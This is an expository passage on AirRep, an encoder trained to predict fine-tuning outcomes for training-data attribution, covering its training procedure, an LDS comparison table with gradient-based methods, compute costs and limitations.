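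### Training an encoder to predict the results of retraining

AirRep, the method that Sun and colleagues developed in 2025, takes a different approach. It is as fast as a text encoder, but its encoder learns from the results of retraining instead of from similarity of meaning. The training data comes from a repeated experiment:

1. Draw 100,000 possible training examples and 10,000 test examples from a large set of instructions and responses.
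2. Draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 training examples, and fine-tune a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each.
3. Record every copy's loss on every test example, and rescale the losses so that different test examples are comparable.

Sun and colleagues did this 100 times, which required 10,000 fine-tuning runs. They then trained the encoder, starting from GTE-Small, to predict which of two subsets would produce the lower loss on a given test example. The encoder's training loss is:

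−Σ w log σ(fᵢ − fⱼ)

The sum runs over pairs of subsets in which subset i did better than subset j. The encoder's scores for the two subsets are fᵢ and fⱼ, and the logistic function σ turns the difference between these scores into a probability. The weight w grows with the difference between the subsets' rescaled losses. It is zero for differences below 0.1, because random variation in training could easily reverse the order of such close results.

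To score a whole subset S for a query q, AirRep computes:

f(q, S) = e(q) · Σ αᵢ e(zᵢ), where αᵢ is proportional to exp(|e(q) · e(zᵢ)|)

Here e is the encoder's vector for a text. The weights αᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for examples with strongly positive or negative scores. An example with a dot product of 2 or −2 gets about seven times the weight of one with a dot product of 0. In a simple sum, irrelevant examples add noise, which can lower a method's linear datamodeling score (LDS). The weighting reduces this noise.

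**Accuracy.** The table shows the LDS, multiplied by 100, for Qwen2.5-0.5B on four sets of instruction data. The encoder was not trained on any of the test data, but some of its training data came from the same FLAN collection.

| Method | Numbers stored per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, one checkpoint | 18,432 | 14.75 | 9.21 | 10.75 | 10.60 | 11.33 |
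| LESS | 8,192 | 16.40 | 9.59 | 13.02 | 25.63 | 16.16 |
| LoGra | 18,432 | 19.75 | 12.38 | 14.88 | 26.82 | 18.45 |
| Hidden states, averaged | 896 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.89 | 11.94 | 3.86 |
| GTE-Small | 384 | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 26.80 | 7.65 |
| AirRep | 384 | 21.11 | 22.58 | 15.14 | 46.08 | 26.23 |

AirRep has the highest score on every dataset, but most of its lead over LoGra comes from Alpaca and SafeRLHF, and the two are almost level on Tulu. The comparison also favours AirRep. Unlike the gradient methods, AirRep was trained to predict the outcome that the LDS measures. For three of the four datasets, the gradients also came from a model fine-tuned on a different set of conversations.

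Much of the advantage also depends on how AirRep scores groups. When Sun and colleagues trained the encoder with a plain average instead of the weights αᵢ, its average LDS was 19.82, only slightly above LoGra's 18.45. The weights have no direct effect when a user ranks single examples, because a group of one always has a weight of 1. AirRep may therefore be only about as good as LoGra at finding the individual sources of a response.

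A test of whether the top-ranked example has the same label as the query supports this. On FLAN, where the label is the task, AirRep's top example matched 86.4% of the time, compared with 85.4% for LoGra and 50.6% for GTE-Small. On SafeRLHF, where the label is whether a response is safe, GTE-Small did best at 90.6%, compared with 87.2% for AirRep. Sun and colleagues suggest that AirRep did worse because the conversations it was trained on contained no harmful content.

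The FLAN result also suggests that the encoder may have learned to recognise tasks. Random subsets contain different numbers of examples from each task, and a model usually does better on a task when it is trained on more examples of it. An encoder could therefore predict many of the retraining results just by recognising the task. That would help in choosing training data, but it would not identify the document a model learned a particular fact from. Sun and colleagues did not test AirRep on fact tracing.

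Once trained, AirRep processes examples about 80 times as fast as LoGra. Preparing the full version took about 200 GPU-hours on eight GPUs, with 20 hours of fine-tuning and 5 hours of encoder training. Sun and colleagues calculate that a smaller version, trained on about 100,000 examples, uses less total compute than LoGra after processing about 475,000 examples, even if the encoder is trained for a single use. This smaller version is only as accurate as LoGra with short vectors. At the speeds they report, the full version would need to process roughly 17 million examples to make up for its preparation.

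A user who can reuse the existing encoder avoids that work. Sun and colleagues took the encoder trained on results from Qwen2.5-0.5B and used it to predict retraining results for models in the same family with up to 7 billion parameters. It did about as well as the best gradient methods. It also beat LoGra on a Llama model with a billion parameters, even when LoGra used that model's own gradients. The experiments cover only fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the method would work for pretraining.

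The successful transfer suggests that much of what the encoder learned holds for several models. But like BM25, AirRep gives the same ranking whichever model produced the response, so it can't explain why one model makes a mistake that another model trained on the same data does not.
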